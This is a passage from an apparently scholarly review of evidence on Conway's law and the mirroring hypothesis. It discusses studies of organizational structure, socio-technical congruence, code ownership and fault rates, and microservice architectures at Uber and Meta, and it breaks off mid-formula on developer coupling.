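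Designers can also change a structure on purpose. Early versions of GnuCash had a core of about 30% of the files. The core dropped to 3.6% in release 1.7.1, shortly before the version used in the pair. Such a large drop in one release looks like a decision rather than a gradual effect of who talks to whom. The browser Mozilla is a clearer case because its architects have confirmed that they meant to make it more modular. A team at Netscape redesigned it in 1998 after outside developers found the code too complex, and its core fell from 29% of the files to 15%. According to *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, an earlier comparison of Mozilla with Linux, the redesigned Mozilla was more modular than Linux. Open-source products can also have large cores, and that of the database PostGres contains 40.1% of its files.

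### Four kernels that look alike

*A Tale of Four Kernels* (Spinellis, 2008) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from some of the same software. It compared the kernels (the central parts) of the Linux, FreeBSD, Solaris and Windows operating systems. FreeBSD's developers are mainly volunteers without a hierarchy, Linux has a pyramid of maintainers with Linus Torvalds at the top, and firms wrote Solaris and Windows. Spinellis chose the measures before collecting the data, to avoid picking those that gave an interesting answer. The four kernels scored about equally overall, and Spinellis concluded that a program's structure mostly reflects what the program has to do, and that the development process has a "marginal, if any" influence.

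Both results can be right, because Spinellis mostly measured features such as function length, code style and file organization. The measures of connections counted direct references and did not follow chains from file to file. Linux and Solaris also look alike in the matched-pair study until indirect dependencies are added. Some of Spinellis's figures fit mirroring, since 21.2% of functions in Linux were visible throughout the system, compared with 45.9% in Solaris.

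Different organizations can produce code that looks similar but may differ in its pattern of dependencies, which matters more to anyone who has to predict the effects of a change. Because the evidence for this comes from five pairs, the case for mirroring needs support from other industries.

### What 142 studies found

Colfer and Baldwin gathered studies in which researchers had looked at both technical dependencies and organizational ties. They searched 19 journals in 2009 and followed up references in 2015. Software was the most common subject, with 39 studies, followed by cars with 19 and semiconductors with 15. Of the 142 studies, 68 asked whether mirroring occurs, and the rest asked how well mirrored or unmirrored organizations performed. The first group came out as follows:

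| Subject of the studies | Full support | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change across an industry | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Work within a firm | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Buyers and suppliers | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| Management of knowledge | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Alliances and consortia | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| **All studies of firms** | **35 (70%)** | **11 (22%)** | **4 (8%)** |
| **Open collaborative projects** | **5 (28%)** | **3 (17%)** | **10 (56%)** |

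This is good evidence that mirroring is common in firms, but it isn't universal. Three of the four contrary studies of firms were about software, the field where people cite Conway's law most.

The row on knowledge is the most relevant to who understands a system. Only two of its six studies found that knowledge was divided the same way as the work. The sample is small, though, and several of the studies relied on patents, which show what a firm knows about a technology but not whether any employee could explain how the whole product behaves.

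The tally counts each study once, whether it examined one project or hundreds. The 70% is therefore the share of studies that found clear mirroring, and the share of firms that mirror could be quite different. Colfer and Baldwin also acknowledge that their classification was subjective, and Baldwin co-wrote several of the studies.

The industry studies also give some evidence on the dispute between Thompson and Conway. In all seven, the product became more modular first, and the industry then broke up into specialized firms. For instance, after IBM introduced System/360, the first modular computer system, new firms entered the market with modules that competed with those of the large manufacturers. This order fits Thompson's view that technology shapes organization. A change in technology can also lead to integration. When the bicycle-parts maker Shimano introduced a drivetrain whose parts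 worked better together than separately made ones, demand for the separate parts disappeared and their makers left the market.

### How open source counts for and against

The matched pairs appear to support the hypothesis with open-source programs, but Colfer and Baldwin found the least support for it in open collaborative projects. The results differ because the two studies measure different things.

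Suppose four volunteers who never talk to each other write a program with two modules, and each of them works on both. There are no calls between the modules. A researcher who compares whole programs will find a loose organization and a modular program, as the hypothesis predicts. Another researcher, who checks the matrices cell by cell for ties between people whose work is interdependent, will count the same project against the hypothesis, because each module has many internal dependencies but the volunteers have no ties, and no group of them corresponds to either module.

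In Colfer and Baldwin's review, five studies of open projects supported Conway's law, four of them because the code was modular. That finding drew partly on a study by Baldwin and colleagues. Without those four, only one of the remaining 14 studies gives full support. Of the ten contrary studies, five described short-lived groups that worked closely in brief spurts, and four found core developers who contributed to many modules. Colfer and Baldwin considered the tenth flawed.

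If volunteers don't mirror, they need another way to coordinate. Often they look at the current state of the program, change it, submit the change and see what happens, and the next person does the same without needing to talk to them. Colfer and Baldwin call this stigmergy, a term also used for the way social insects coordinate through traces they leave in their surroundings. It works only when people can choose well without predicting what others will do, so it suits small contributions best. For harder work, developers can form temporary ties. In the FreeBSD project, developers who lived far apart sometimes worked on the same module within a single day.

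Gosme proposes that open-source projects also satisfy Conway's law. In a mature project, the established interfaces would enforce the boundaries between parts, as managers do in a firm, because contributions that don't fit the interfaces get filtered out. This is plausible, but it stretches the law a good deal. If the architecture can count as the organizational constraint, it's hard to see how any project could break the law.

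In open source projects, anyone can read the code inside a module, and core contributors work across the whole program and talk to one another often. This should help them understand the system as a whole, even though the work is divided. However, the studies recorded who changed what and who communicated with whom, so they don't show whether those contributors could predict the system's behavior.

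### Splitting the work too early

The other 74 studies asked about performance. For the 64 that concerned firms, Colfer and Baldwin found:

| Organization | Performed well | Performed poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored | 21 | 6 |
| Partially mirrored | 20 | 0 |
| Unmirrored | 13 | 10 |

(The cells add up to 70, apparently because some studies had more than one finding.)

The ten poor performers in the bottom row all made the same mistake, premature modularization. They reorganized to suit a product they believed was modular, but it had latent dependencies. When these emerged, the firms had no suitable ties for dealing with them and had to improvise.

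In the 1990s and early 2000s, several carmakers wanted their suppliers to design and test whole modules, partly to save on labor. Ford made the change quickly and failed. Hyundai moved more slowly and, according to Colfer and Baldwin, appeared to be succeeding. They attribute the difference to the time needed to find and resolve the many dependencies in a car, work that executives cannot complete by decree.

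Firms can misunderstand each other even when interfaces are explicit. Chrysler gave a supplier detailed interface specifications for the windshield wipers of the Jeep Cherokee, but the supplier misunderstood some of them. The design failed, and the two firms had to start again. The second attempt succeeded after they made a habit of face-to-face meetings and daily phone calls.

These cases are good evidence that a division of labor can leave important dependencies without an owner, but weaker evidence that firms generally perform better when their organizations mirror their products. The ten firms thought their organizations matched their products, and researchers classified them as unmirrored because of dependencies that came to light later. Anyone who looks hard enough at a failed project will probably find a neglected dependency. In a fair test, researchers would have to look just as hard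 for such dependencies in successful projects.

### The mirroring trap

A firm whose structure matches its product can also suffer for it later. In five of the six cases in which mirrored organizations did poorly, Colfer and Baldwin found a mirroring trap. The firm had organized itself around the existing product so well that it couldn't respond when someone else connected the parts in a new way.

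*Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) provides the classic case, a study of firms that made photolithographic alignment equipment for manufacturing semiconductors. Each new generation of equipment linked the components differently, and each time a different firm took the lead in the market. The old leaders still understood the components, but their knowledge of how the components worked together lost its value because it was built into teams and routines that still reflected the old design. Henderson and Clark argued that firms find such a loss hard to recognize and correct.

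The way work is divided among firms can hold back a whole industry. In the United States, construction is split among many specialized firms, in line with current technology and practice. Two studies discussed by Colfer and Baldwin found that the industry couldn't adopt improvements that required coordination across several firms. Each firm might do excellent work but have no reason, or no power, to change how its work fits with that of the others.

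The trap also means that a close match between organization and product is not by itself evidence that anyone now understands the connections. The match may be left over from a time when somebody did understand them.

### Knowing more than the task requires

Colfer and Baldwin recommend addressing both problems with partial mirroring, in which some people's knowledge extends beyond their tasks. A firm that buys parts from suppliers, as aircraft-engine makers do, may keep its own experts on those parts. Such people can notice latent dependencies and see when the old way of connecting the parts has stopped making sense.

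Partial mirroring has a record of 20 successes and no failures, but this is not a reliable success rate because management researchers like to study best practice and so tend to visit successful firms. If half of all firms that tried partial mirroring failed, a researcher who visited only the survivors would still see it succeed every time. Colfer and Baldwin give this warning themselves, and they found that successes outnumber failures by 48 to 16 across their performance studies. They also say that partial mirroring costs more to maintain than strict mirroring. The evidence supports the claim that many successful firms use partial mirroring, but it doesn't show how often the practice fails or whether those firms could simply afford the extra experts.

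The 13 unmirrored successes show other ways to spread knowledge. Nine involved relational contracts, long-term relationships in which firms cooperate beyond what a court could enforce. Toyota, Honda and Nissan, for example, taught their methods to suppliers and set clear rules for sharing the gains. In the other four, a close-knit team inside one firm deliberately built a modular product, although such teams tend to let modules become interdependent. Black & Decker did this with its power tools, Sony with the Walkman and Netscape with Mozilla. These firms overcame the constraint Conway described, but only by making modularity a top priority.

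### When firms mirror less

Researchers have since moved from asking whether firms mirror to asking when they do. *Beyond the “Mirroring” Hypothesis*, a study of 100 components at three air conditioner makers, found that firms shared less information with the suppliers of loosely coupled components, as long as the product's architecture was stable at the component level. The relationships still worked better when the two sides shared more information, though the benefit was smaller for modular components. Modularity seems to replace some communication, but firms that rely on it to stop communicating altogether may work less well with their suppliers.

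Sorkun and Furlan (2017) reviewed the literature again, comparing "orthodox" papers that confirm the hypothesis with a "critique" group that questions it. From the critical papers they drew six conditions that affect whether modular products lead to modular organizations:

- how fast component technology changes and how varied it is
- how new the product's architecture is
- how complex the architecture is
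- how widely skills are spread among suppliers
- how strong the rivalry is between leading firms and suppliers
- how much logistics cost

The list is useful, but six overlapping conditions can explain almost any result after the fact. *Toward a Contingent Model of Mirroring Between Product and Organization* (Leo, 2019) found that support for the mirroring hypothesis was still inconsistent and that researchers hadn't agreed on why.

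All six conditions concern the product or its makers. In *Breaking Mirror for the Customers*, Leo (2022) asked whether customers matter too, using data on 173 firms that build computer systems to a common industry standard. The standard lets a firm buy every part from a catalogue and combine the parts without knowing how they work inside. Strict mirroring predicts that firms will do this, but they were less likely to rely on ready-made parts when their customers demanded high performance or reliability.

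The reasoning about reliability applies well to system-level behavior, because faults in a modular product often come from unintended interactions between parts and may show up only after all the parts are put together. To find these faults, engineers need to know how several parts work internally and how they affect one another. A firm has a reason to pay for that knowledge when its customers would lose a lot of money in a failure.

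Leo kept the product's architecture roughly constant while the customers varied, which is a strength. But the data come from a single period, so they can't show that a change in customers' demands would change a firm. They also measure what engineers understood only indirectly, by whether their firms used ready-made parts. A firm might design its own parts for reliability and still keep the designers in separate teams that rarely speak.

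## Measurements inside single projects

Comparisons between firms can't show whether the people who needed to talk to each other did, so researchers have studied single projects using the records that developers leave as they work. A version control system stores every change to the code with its author and date. A tracking system stores each request for a change and the discussion about it.

Conway's law is only the claim that a system and its organization will match, not that the match is beneficial. Bacchelli, in *Socio-technical Aspects*, treats the benefit as a possible corollary of the law. Most measurements inside projects test this corollary, so evidence against it isn't necessarily evidence against the law.

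### Congruence for three developers

The usual measure is congruence, the share of required coordination that actually takes place. A project's dependencies determine what coordination is required. Marcelo Cataldo and colleagues introduced the measure in 2006 and developed it further in 2008. *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures* (Cataldo and Herbsleb, 2013) explains how to calculate it from two matrices.

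Suppose three developers work on the online shop, and treat each program as a single file. Ana works on the basket, Ben on the basket and payment, and Cleo on delivery. The assignment matrix $T_A$ has a row for each developer and a column for each file (basket, payment, delivery), with a 1 where the developer has changed the file. The dependency matrix $T_D$ counts how often two files changed in the same task, and its diagonal counts how often each file changed at all:

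$$T_A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad T_D=\begin{pmatrix}6&2&0\\2&7&4\\0&4&5\end{pmatrix}$$

The coordination requirements are the product of the two matrices and the transpose of the first (the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped):

$$C_R = T_A\,T_D\,T_A^{\mathsf{T}}=\begin{pmatrix}6&8&0\\8&17&4\\0&4&5\end{pmatrix}$$

The first multiplication links each developer to the files that tend to change along with their own. The second links those files to the people who work on them. Ana and Ben score 8, with six from changes to the basket, which they share, and two from the times when the basket and payment changed together. Ben and Cleo score 4. Ana and Cleo score 0 because the basket and delivery have never changed in the same task.

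Now suppose that Ana talks to both Ben and Cleo, but Ben and Cleo never talk. Of the two pairs that need to coordinate, only Ana and Ben do, so congruence is 50%. Ana's conversations with Cleo don't affect the result because those two don't need to coordinate.

Congruence leaves out pairs who don't need to coordinate because including them would overstate how well the organization matches the system. In a product with 50 parts and 200 interfaces, 1,025 of the 1,225 possible pairs of parts don't interact. If none of the designers ever spoke, the drawings of the system and the organization would still agree on those 1,025 pairs, or 84% of the total, but congruence would be zero.

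These measurements depend heavily on what counts as coordination. Cataldo and Herbsleb used four criteria: whether two developers were on the same team, worked at the same site, commented on the same change request, or discussed it in a chat channel. Three people who didn't know the research questions used the chat logs to decide who had talked to whom about each request. On a sample that all three read, 98.2% of their networks were identical. The team and site criteria are cruder because they assume that people who share a team or site talk to each other.

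### Speed and faults at two companies

The 2006 study covered 809 change requests at a company that made a data storage system. Its 114 developers worked in eight teams at three sites in North America. Their coordination needs changed substantially from week to week, and many of those needs crossed team boundaries. The 2008 study of the same project found that past joint changes to files were a better predictor of who needed to coordinate than calls between the files were. Developers also completed requests faster when congruence was higher, by all four criteria.

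Cataldo and Herbsleb then repeated the test on software for cars, written by 380 developers in 37 teams at eight sites in Europe and India. For this project they had data only on teams and sites, but the effect was in the same direction. In both projects they controlled for factors including the size of the change, the developers' experience and the teams' workload, so bigger tasks alone don't explain the difference.

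Each kind of congruence had a fairly small effect on its own, but together they were the second most important factor in shortening tasks at the storage company and the third at the car project, behind experience. Tasks split between sites took about two and a half times as long as similar tasks done at one site, according to Herbsleb and Mockus in *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development*.

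For faults, Cataldo and Herbsleb asked whether developers later had to change a file to fix a defect in the field. Few defects in the car software got that far, because a defect after release can force a recall, so for that project they used defects from integration and system testing. They estimated how the probability of a fault would change if a file went from the lowest observed value of a measure to the highest:

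| Measure | Storage system | Car software |
|---|---|---|
| Same-team congruence, lowest to highest | 0.156 to 0.421 | 0.009 to 0.891 |
| Resulting change in fault probability | –18.6% | –7.6% |
| Change in fault probability from clustering of dependencies | –71.6% | –90.4% |

Clustering is high when the files that change along with a given file also tend to change with one another. This property of the code made far more difference than whether the right people shared a team.

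The storage company had 27 components and gave each one to a single team. Yet no file had a same-team congruence above 0.421, meaning that fewer than half of the pairs who needed to coordinate were teammates. Same-team congruence also fell over time in both projects. On average, a developer at the storage company had about 27 coordination needs a month, of which about three were new. A developer in the car project had about 26, five of them new. A manager who drew the team boundaries well in the first year would therefore have had to keep redrawing them.

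Eighteen developers at the storage company coped better than the rest. They made half of all the changes, and their tasks involved more coordination across teams. Over time they became good at reaching the right people through chat and the tracking system, which most of their colleagues never did. If anyone at the company understood the whole system, it was probably some of these 18, but the records of whom they talked to don't measure how much they could have explained.

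### Jet engines and Windows

In 2004, Manuel Sosa and colleagues compared the interfaces in a jet engine with the contacts between its design teams. According to *Identifying Coordination Problems in Software Development* (Amrit, van Hillegersberg and Kumar, 2012), the study found a "strong tendency for design interactions and team interactions to be aligned". Mismatches were more likely across organizational and system boundaries, where people probably know least about each other's work. Amrit and colleagues also cite Gokpinar, who studied a car and found more incident reports where the organization fitted the product less well.

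Microsoft provides the best-known evidence on faults. Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008), in *The Influence of Organizational Structure On Software Quality*, measured the complexity of the organization behind Windows Vista. One of their measures captured how diverse the contributors to a piece of code were, on the theory that a very mixed group would cause more mismatches and broken builds. They then used the organizational measures to predict which parts of Vista would be prone to failure, and compared them with more familiar measures of the code:

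| Basis of the prediction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Churn (how much the code changed) | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Coverage (how much of the code the tests ran) | 83.8% | 54.4% |

Precision is the share of flagged parts that were failure-prone, and recall is the share of failure-prone parts that the model flagged. Out of every 100 failure-prone parts, the model based on organizational measures would miss 16, compared with 20 for the churn model and 34 for the complexity model.

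A description of the organization predicted failures better than any description of the code, but its lead over churn was modest and the result comes from a single product. The organization's structure may also predict failures without causing them. Perhaps many groups had to work on the parts of Vista that did the hardest jobs, and those parts would have failed often however the teams were arranged. The diversity of contributors also doesn't measure communication. Two parts with the same mix of contributors would get the same score even if one part's contributors talked every day and the other's never did.

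### Owners of code

Ownership can also predict faults. In these studies, it means responsibility for writing code, and researchers usually treat whoever made the most changes as the owner. If one developer made 70 of the 100 changes to a program, the owner's share is 70%.

In *Don't Touch My Code! Examining the Effects of Ownership on Software Quality*, Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2011) studied Windows Vista and Windows 7. In both, faults before release and failures afterwards were related to the top owner's share of a component and to the number of developers with little expertise in it. Components without a clear owner were more likely to be defective.

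The finding has been less consistent outside Microsoft. *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010) found a relationship between ownership and quality in Vista, the programming tool Eclipse and the browser Firefox, but its strength varied with how each project worked. *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, a later replication at Microsoft, mentions a study of open-source software by Foucault and colleagues that raised doubts about whether ownership affects quality. The replication also points out that managers can't do much with a finding about whole binaries (large compiled pieces of a program), because redrawing them to suit the owners would break the architecture.

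Even where the finding holds, it is weak evidence about the system as a whole. A strong owner probably knows one component very well. If a firm treated the result as a rule and kept outsiders away from every component, it would lose the wider knowledge that partial mirroring preserves.

### Twenty-five projects with little effect

The most serious evidence against the corollary comes from *In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence* (Mauerer, Joblin and colleagues, 2021). It covers 25 large open-source projects (though its table lists 26), including Hadoop, Spark and Subversion. The projects had between 25 and about 1,350 developers and histories of three to more than ten years. By Mauerer and colleagues' count, Cataldo's earlier studies covered two projects and 154 developers.

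They divided each history into three-month windows and searched for two patterns. In a triangle, two developers change the same file. In a square, they change different files that depend on each other. A pattern counts in favor of congruence if the two developers also communicated on the mailing list or the issue tracker, and against it if they didn't. For a file with $M$ patterns in favor and $A$ against, one of the scores was:

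$$r = 2\,\frac{A-M}{A+M}$$

The score runs from –2, when every pair communicated, to 2, when none did. A file with three pairs that did not communicate and one that did would score $2(3-1)/(3+1) = 1$.

Mauerer and colleagues compared the counts of these patterns with counts from randomly rewired networks in which each node kept the same number of links. The real counts almost always differed sharply from the random ones, so chance alone did not explain them.

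They then tested whether the scores were related to bugs per line of code and to churn, which they took as a sign of poor quality. File length and the number of developers who worked on a file were consistently related to these measures, but congruence barely was. Its share of the combined size of all the coefficients rarely exceeded 10% and was often below 5%. The direction of the relationship also changed between periods, so the same pattern of communication went with fewer bugs in one quarter and more in another.

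The result held for three ways of detecting dependencies: calls between files, joint changes, and similar wording in programmers' comments. It also held when congruence was compared with bugs in the time window before or after, which would have revealed a delayed effect. Noisy data is unlikely to explain the result, because the simpler models typically explained about 60% of the variation and the more flexible ones usually over 80%.

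Mauerer and colleagues concluded that project managers who want fewer bugs shouldn't spend much time optimizing who talks to whom. They also wrote that, for practical purposes, it "does not matter much" whether Conway's law holds.

They also reread Cataldo's 2006 results, in which structural congruence (whether the developers who needed to coordinate shared a team) had a coefficient of –0.05 for the time a request took, compared with –0.4 for the request's priority. Changing teams takes far more work than changing a priority, which takes a mouse click. This is a fair point about effort, but it considers only one kind of congruence, and Cataldo and Herbsleb's case depends on the combined effect of several. The two sides are closer on faults than their conclusions suggest. A drop of 18.6% across the whole observed range would be a small gain from a reorganization, which could never move every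 file from the bottom of the range to the top.

### Replies open to defenders of the law

Mauerer and colleagues' result conflicts with Cataldo and Herbsleb's findings on faults. It doesn't affect the findings on speed, because Mauerer's team didn't measure how long tasks took.

Defenders can also point out that all the projects were open source, the setting where Colfer and Baldwin found the least support for mirroring. Mauerer and colleagues consider this a minor problem because firms now use many of the same tools and methods. But their figures for one project, the database HBase, suggest that the problem is real. In one three-month period, the median HBase file scored 2, meaning that none of its relevant pairs had communicated on record. HBase's developers evidently built the database despite this, which counts against the corollary. The lack of recorded communication also left the test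 with relatively few well-coordinated files to compare with the rest.

A stronger objection to the study by Mauerer and colleagues is that it looked at pairs of developers and pairs of files, while Conway wrote about groups. Suppose two teams of five work on connected files, and each has one person who deals with the other team. Of the 25 pairs across the two teams, only one communicates. The study's score would be close to its worst value even if those two people settled every problem between the teams. Mauerer and colleagues accept that an effect might exist at a level above pairs of files.

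They also note that all their projects had architectures of average quality, neither very tangled nor very cleanly divided. Communication may matter more in tangled systems, which they propose to study next.

These replies are a better defense of Conway's law than of the advice people draw from it. A manager who accepts all of them still has no reason to expect more communication between individual developers to reduce bugs in a reasonably well-divided system.

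### When more talk is a bad sign

*Assessing the impact of socio-technical congruence in software development*, a 2022 review, covered 46 publications on congruence, most of them from 2008 to 2019. Later papers don't always agree on what the older ones found. Amrit and colleagues report that Kwan and colleagues found little relation between congruence and successful builds in most cases, while Adaba (2026), in *Development Bursts, Socio-Technical Congruence, and Delivery Reliability in Distributed Open-Source Software Projects*, cites the same research as showing that misalignment predicts failed builds.

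Adaba's study looked at bursts, short periods when a project's activity rises well above its usual level. It covered 45,981 bursts in 6,401 open-source projects and compared each project only with itself at other times. This controls for lasting differences between projects, such as a better architecture or a friendlier community. The study defined congruence as the share of developer pairs connected through proposed code changes who also communicated during the burst. Congruence averaged about 60%.

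Congruence was higher in more intense bursts and slightly lower in those that involved more people and more parts of the code. Experienced teams maintained it better when the work was complex. Adaba scored delivery by how quickly developers resolved issues, how many they closed, and how closures compared with new issues. Surprisingly, congruence on its own had a weak positive correlation with delivery (0.11), but the relationship turned negative once Adaba controlled for the demands of the burst.

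Adaba suggests that congruence partly reflects the burden of coordination. Developers talk more when the work is going badly or the parts are hard to fit together, so a high congruence score may be a sign of trouble. This is plausible, and it might also help explain why the direction of the effect kept changing in Mauerer and colleagues' data. But the negative sign may partly result from the choice of controls, because they included the number of issues in the burst, and the delivery score is built from issues. Adaba also warns that congruence and delivery may affect each other within the same burst, and doesn't claim to have found a cause.

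### Faults that belong to no file

The evidence for a benefit is therefore strongest for speed inside firms, where having the right contacts was associated with somewhat faster work. The effect on faults was modest in two firms and close to zero in open-source projects. Neither speed nor the number of faults measures understanding. A developer can close a request quickly with a patch that nobody could justify a month later, as group B nearly did with the compiler in Naur's story. A team that understands its program well may also notice and report more bugs, which would make its record look worse.

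Fault counts are especially likely to miss system-level problems, because researchers assign each fault to a file. If Cleo responded to the shop's nine requests per click by making delivery faster, the records would include a change to delivery and no fault anywhere else.

Congruence also misses latent dependencies. The basket and delivery have never changed in the same task, so the calculation doesn't count Ana and Cleo as needing to talk, although Ana's retry setting helps to determine Cleo's workload. If Ben and Cleo began to talk, congruence would reach 100%, but the dependency between the basket and delivery would still be latent. It would enter the matrix only after someone had discovered it and changed both files in one task. This gap is serious. *Software Dependencies, Work Dependencies, and Their Impact on Failures* (Roberts, Mockus and colleagues, 2009) notes that the faults customers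 report often come from dependencies that the developers didn't recognize.

Researchers could test understanding directly by asking developers, before a release, which programs a change will affect, and then comparing their answers with what happens. Version control records don't contain these predictions.

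## Observations of large service architectures

Asking developers for predictions would be most useful in a system of hundreds or thousands of services, where one person is least likely to know everything. Evidence about how well developers understand systems of that size is mostly indirect and comes from companies' accounts of their own software, commit histories, ownership records, and incidents.

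### Fifty services and twelve teams

Gluck (2020) reports in *Introducing Domain-Oriented Microservice Architecture* that Uber engineers had to work through around 50 services across 12 teams to find the root cause of a problem. Gluck doesn't say what the problem was or how often this happened, so the figure is an anecdote rather than an average. Gluck was also arguing for a new architecture and so had a reason to pick a bad case.

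Uber had about 2,200 critical services. The search in this anecdote covered only around 2% of them, yet it spanned 12 teams. The information the engineers needed was not in one place when they started, though they may have been able to explain the fault once they had finished.

Around 2012, Uber ran mainly on two large programs, and a single bad change could take all of Uber offline. Uber split its software into separate services to reduce this risk and give each piece of code a clear owner. But as the company grew from hundreds of engineers to thousands, teams began to write code inside each other's services, change each other's data models and release new versions on the owners' behalf. As a result, a team could own a service without knowing everything in it.

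Uber's engineers had trouble navigating the company's services long before 2020. Uber's *Service-Oriented Architecture*, a post from when the company had just over 500 services, describes finding the right one as "arduous". High Scalability's *Lessons Learned from Scaling Uber to 2000 Engineers*, a write-up of a talk, gives a rough count of 1,000 services in April 2016 and says the number changed too fast to count accurately. So even knowing whom to ask, the lowest grade of understanding, was already difficult when Uber had a quarter to a half as many services as it later did.

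Service turnover makes the system harder to understand because engineers' knowledge of it goes out of date. Gluck puts the half-life of an Uber service at 1.5 years. At that rate, 1,100 of the 2,200 services would remain after 18 months and 550 after three years.

Uber responded by grouping the 2,200 services into 70 domains, such as fares or map search. Each domain has a gateway, a single entry point that other domains use and that hides the services behind it. Rules about layers limit which domains may depend on which. There are about 2.4 million possible pairs of services but only 2,415 possible pairs of domains. Gluck reports that teams needed 25–50% less time to start using a new feature, although Uber had built only about half of the domains by then.

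Putting groups of services behind gateways applies Parnas's idea of hiding design decisions, but an engineer tracing a fault may still have to look behind the gateways. Gluck's figures measure how long things take to build, and there is no later figure to compare with the 50 services.

### How many services Meta has

Outside readers can't check Uber's figures. *Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture* (Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan, 2023) provides better evidence, using 22 months of logs from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. On December 21, 2022, Meta had 18,500 active services. Each service can run as many identical copies, and the total across all services was over 12 million. Each team has complete control over how it builds its own services, so no central group coordinates how the services fit together.

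The figure of 18,500 needs care. On an average day, about 60% of the services came from one platform, which gives every machine-learning model it hosts a service name of its own. Huye and colleagues noticed the odd pattern in the names and learned the reason from Meta's engineers. They call software of this kind "ill-fitting" and found no systematic way to identify all of it. They therefore set aside only the two cases that distorted their results most, this platform and a scheduler for training jobs:

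| | All services | Without the two ill-fitting cases |
|---|---|---|
| Active services | 18,500 | 7,400 |
| Running copies | over 12 million | 11.2 million |
| Services that call a typical service (median) | 4 | 3 |
| Services that a typical service calls (median) | 4 | 6 |
| Most callers of any one service | 14,084 | 2,968 |

Even the size of the system is therefore something that the logs alone don't reveal.

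The paper also gives two figures for the number of connections between services, 393,622 in the main text and "over 180,000" in the summary of findings, and doesn't explain the difference. The larger one looks wrong, because 18,500 services with an average of 14 callers each would have only 259,000 connections. Perhaps it counts each connection twice. Either way, the services are sparsely connected, with at most about 0.1% of the 342 million possible connections.

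This sparseness helps the teams, because someone whose service has four callers and calls four others can get to know all eight. It doesn't help them understand the chains beyond those neighbors, which is where the extra truck in the chain of stores came from.

A few services are connected to nearly everything. At Meta, the one with 14,084 callers stores the credentials that other services need. Zabardast, Paudel and Gonzalez-Huerta (2026), in *The Dependency Black Hole*, found similar hubs in an anonymous company's product with 267 services, where dependencies accumulated on services for identity, configuration and other shared needs. They discussed the results every two weeks with managers and developers, who consistently recognized the same small set of central services. This is modest evidence that experienced staff understood the system as a whole, though they might not have been able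 to predict the effects of changing those services.

Zabardast and colleagues also propose that a service architecture tends to collapse around such hubs once it passes a certain size. They have not yet tested this over time, and Meta's much larger system only partly supports it. That system has some enormous hubs, but its connections don't follow a power law, the pattern in which a handful of giant hubs dominates a network.

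The study's method may be more informative than its theory. Mapping the 267 services required combining data from code, running programs and task records, then discarding entries with missing service names or ambiguous owners. The company evidently had no single, clean map of its own.

A map of Meta's services would also go out of date quickly. Of the services that Huye and colleagues observed over 22 months, excluding the ill-fitting cases, only 40% existed for the whole period, and 7.7% disappeared within a week of appearing.

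### Following one request

Nobody needs to know 7,400 services to understand a request that uses two of them. Huye and colleagues also looked at 6.5 million traces from a single day. A trace records the services that a request passes through, and these traces covered three kinds of work:

| Kind of request | Different services, median | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing advertisements | 2 | 18 | 307 |
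| Fetching notifications | 13 | 39 | 96 |
| Ranking items, such as posts | 2 | 14 | 36 |

These numbers are evidence that a huge architecture need not be hopelessly obscure. Half of the advertising requests involved at most two services, so two people who knew those services could probably explain what happened. Even at the 99th percentile, a request involved fewer services than the search at Uber did.

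The traces are incomplete because some services limit how much they record and others record nothing. Among the ranking requests, 80% of the paths that reached a third level of calls broke off there in the trace. Most ranking requests did not go that deep, so their traces are unaffected. The gaps are therefore mainly in the long paths, where an engineer is most likely to need help.

Huye and colleagues then found that a request's starting point alone didn't predict the overall shape of its trace, but that predicting one step ahead was more successful. Depending on the kind of request, between 72% and 82% of the callers they examined each used one particular combination of services more than half the time. The number of calls still varied a lot, in some cases even for the same caller.

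Of everything in the logs, this comes closest to separating local knowledge from system-level knowledge, and the local part is clearly easier. But the researchers were predicting from names. An engineer who has read the code might do much better, though the results can't show how much.

### Developers who work on every service

If teams worked only on their own services, nobody would know several services first-hand. Commit histories can show whether this happens. Practitioners often recommend that one team own each service, and some add that a team should have only one. *One Microservice per Developer* (Amoroso d'Aragona, Li and colleagues, 2023) turns this advice into the testable rule that each developer should commit to only one service, and examines 38 open-source projects with 379 services in total.

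Hardly any project followed the rule. In 16 projects, one person had committed to every service, and in another 10, several people had. In the remaining 12, developers worked on more than one service, but nobody had committed to all of them. These groups account for all 38 projects, so none complied, although the paper reports elsewhere that two did. The discrepancy makes little difference to the result.

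Most of the projects were small. One contained 155 of the 379 services, and the other 37 projects averaged about six each. Somebody who has worked on all six services of a small project may well understand the whole of it, but that is not a safe assumption at Uber.

A commit is also weak evidence that a developer knows a service, since a person who corrects one line in each of 17 services counts as having worked on all 17. Amoroso d'Aragona and colleagues partly allow for this by counting how often developers went back to a service after working on another. In 53% of the projects, the median developer never did. Many developers who changed several services may have moved from one to the next, and their knowledge of the earlier ones would go out of date as other people changed them.

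The rule is stricter than the advice behind it, since some practitioners let a team have several services. Amoroso d'Aragona and colleagues point out that volunteers pick tasks rather than services, and often have no fixed teams. So the study shows that open-source developers cross service boundaries freely, but it provides little evidence about firms, where managers can assign people to services and keep them there.

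### Measuring coupling between teams

Counting services per developer ignores how much work a person does on each. Li, Amoroso d'Aragona and Taibi (2023), in *Evaluating Microservice Organizational Coupling based on Cross-service Contribution*, proposed a measure that takes account of it. Two services are organizationally coupled if the same people contribute a lot to both and keep switching between them. Li, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Organizational Decoupling in Microservices Through Key Developer Allocation*, give the formula. If a developer has contributed $a$ lines to one service and $b$ to another, in $n$ commits with $k$ switches between the two, the coupling that this developer causes is

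$$\frac{2ab}{a+b}\times\frac{k}{2(n-1)}$$

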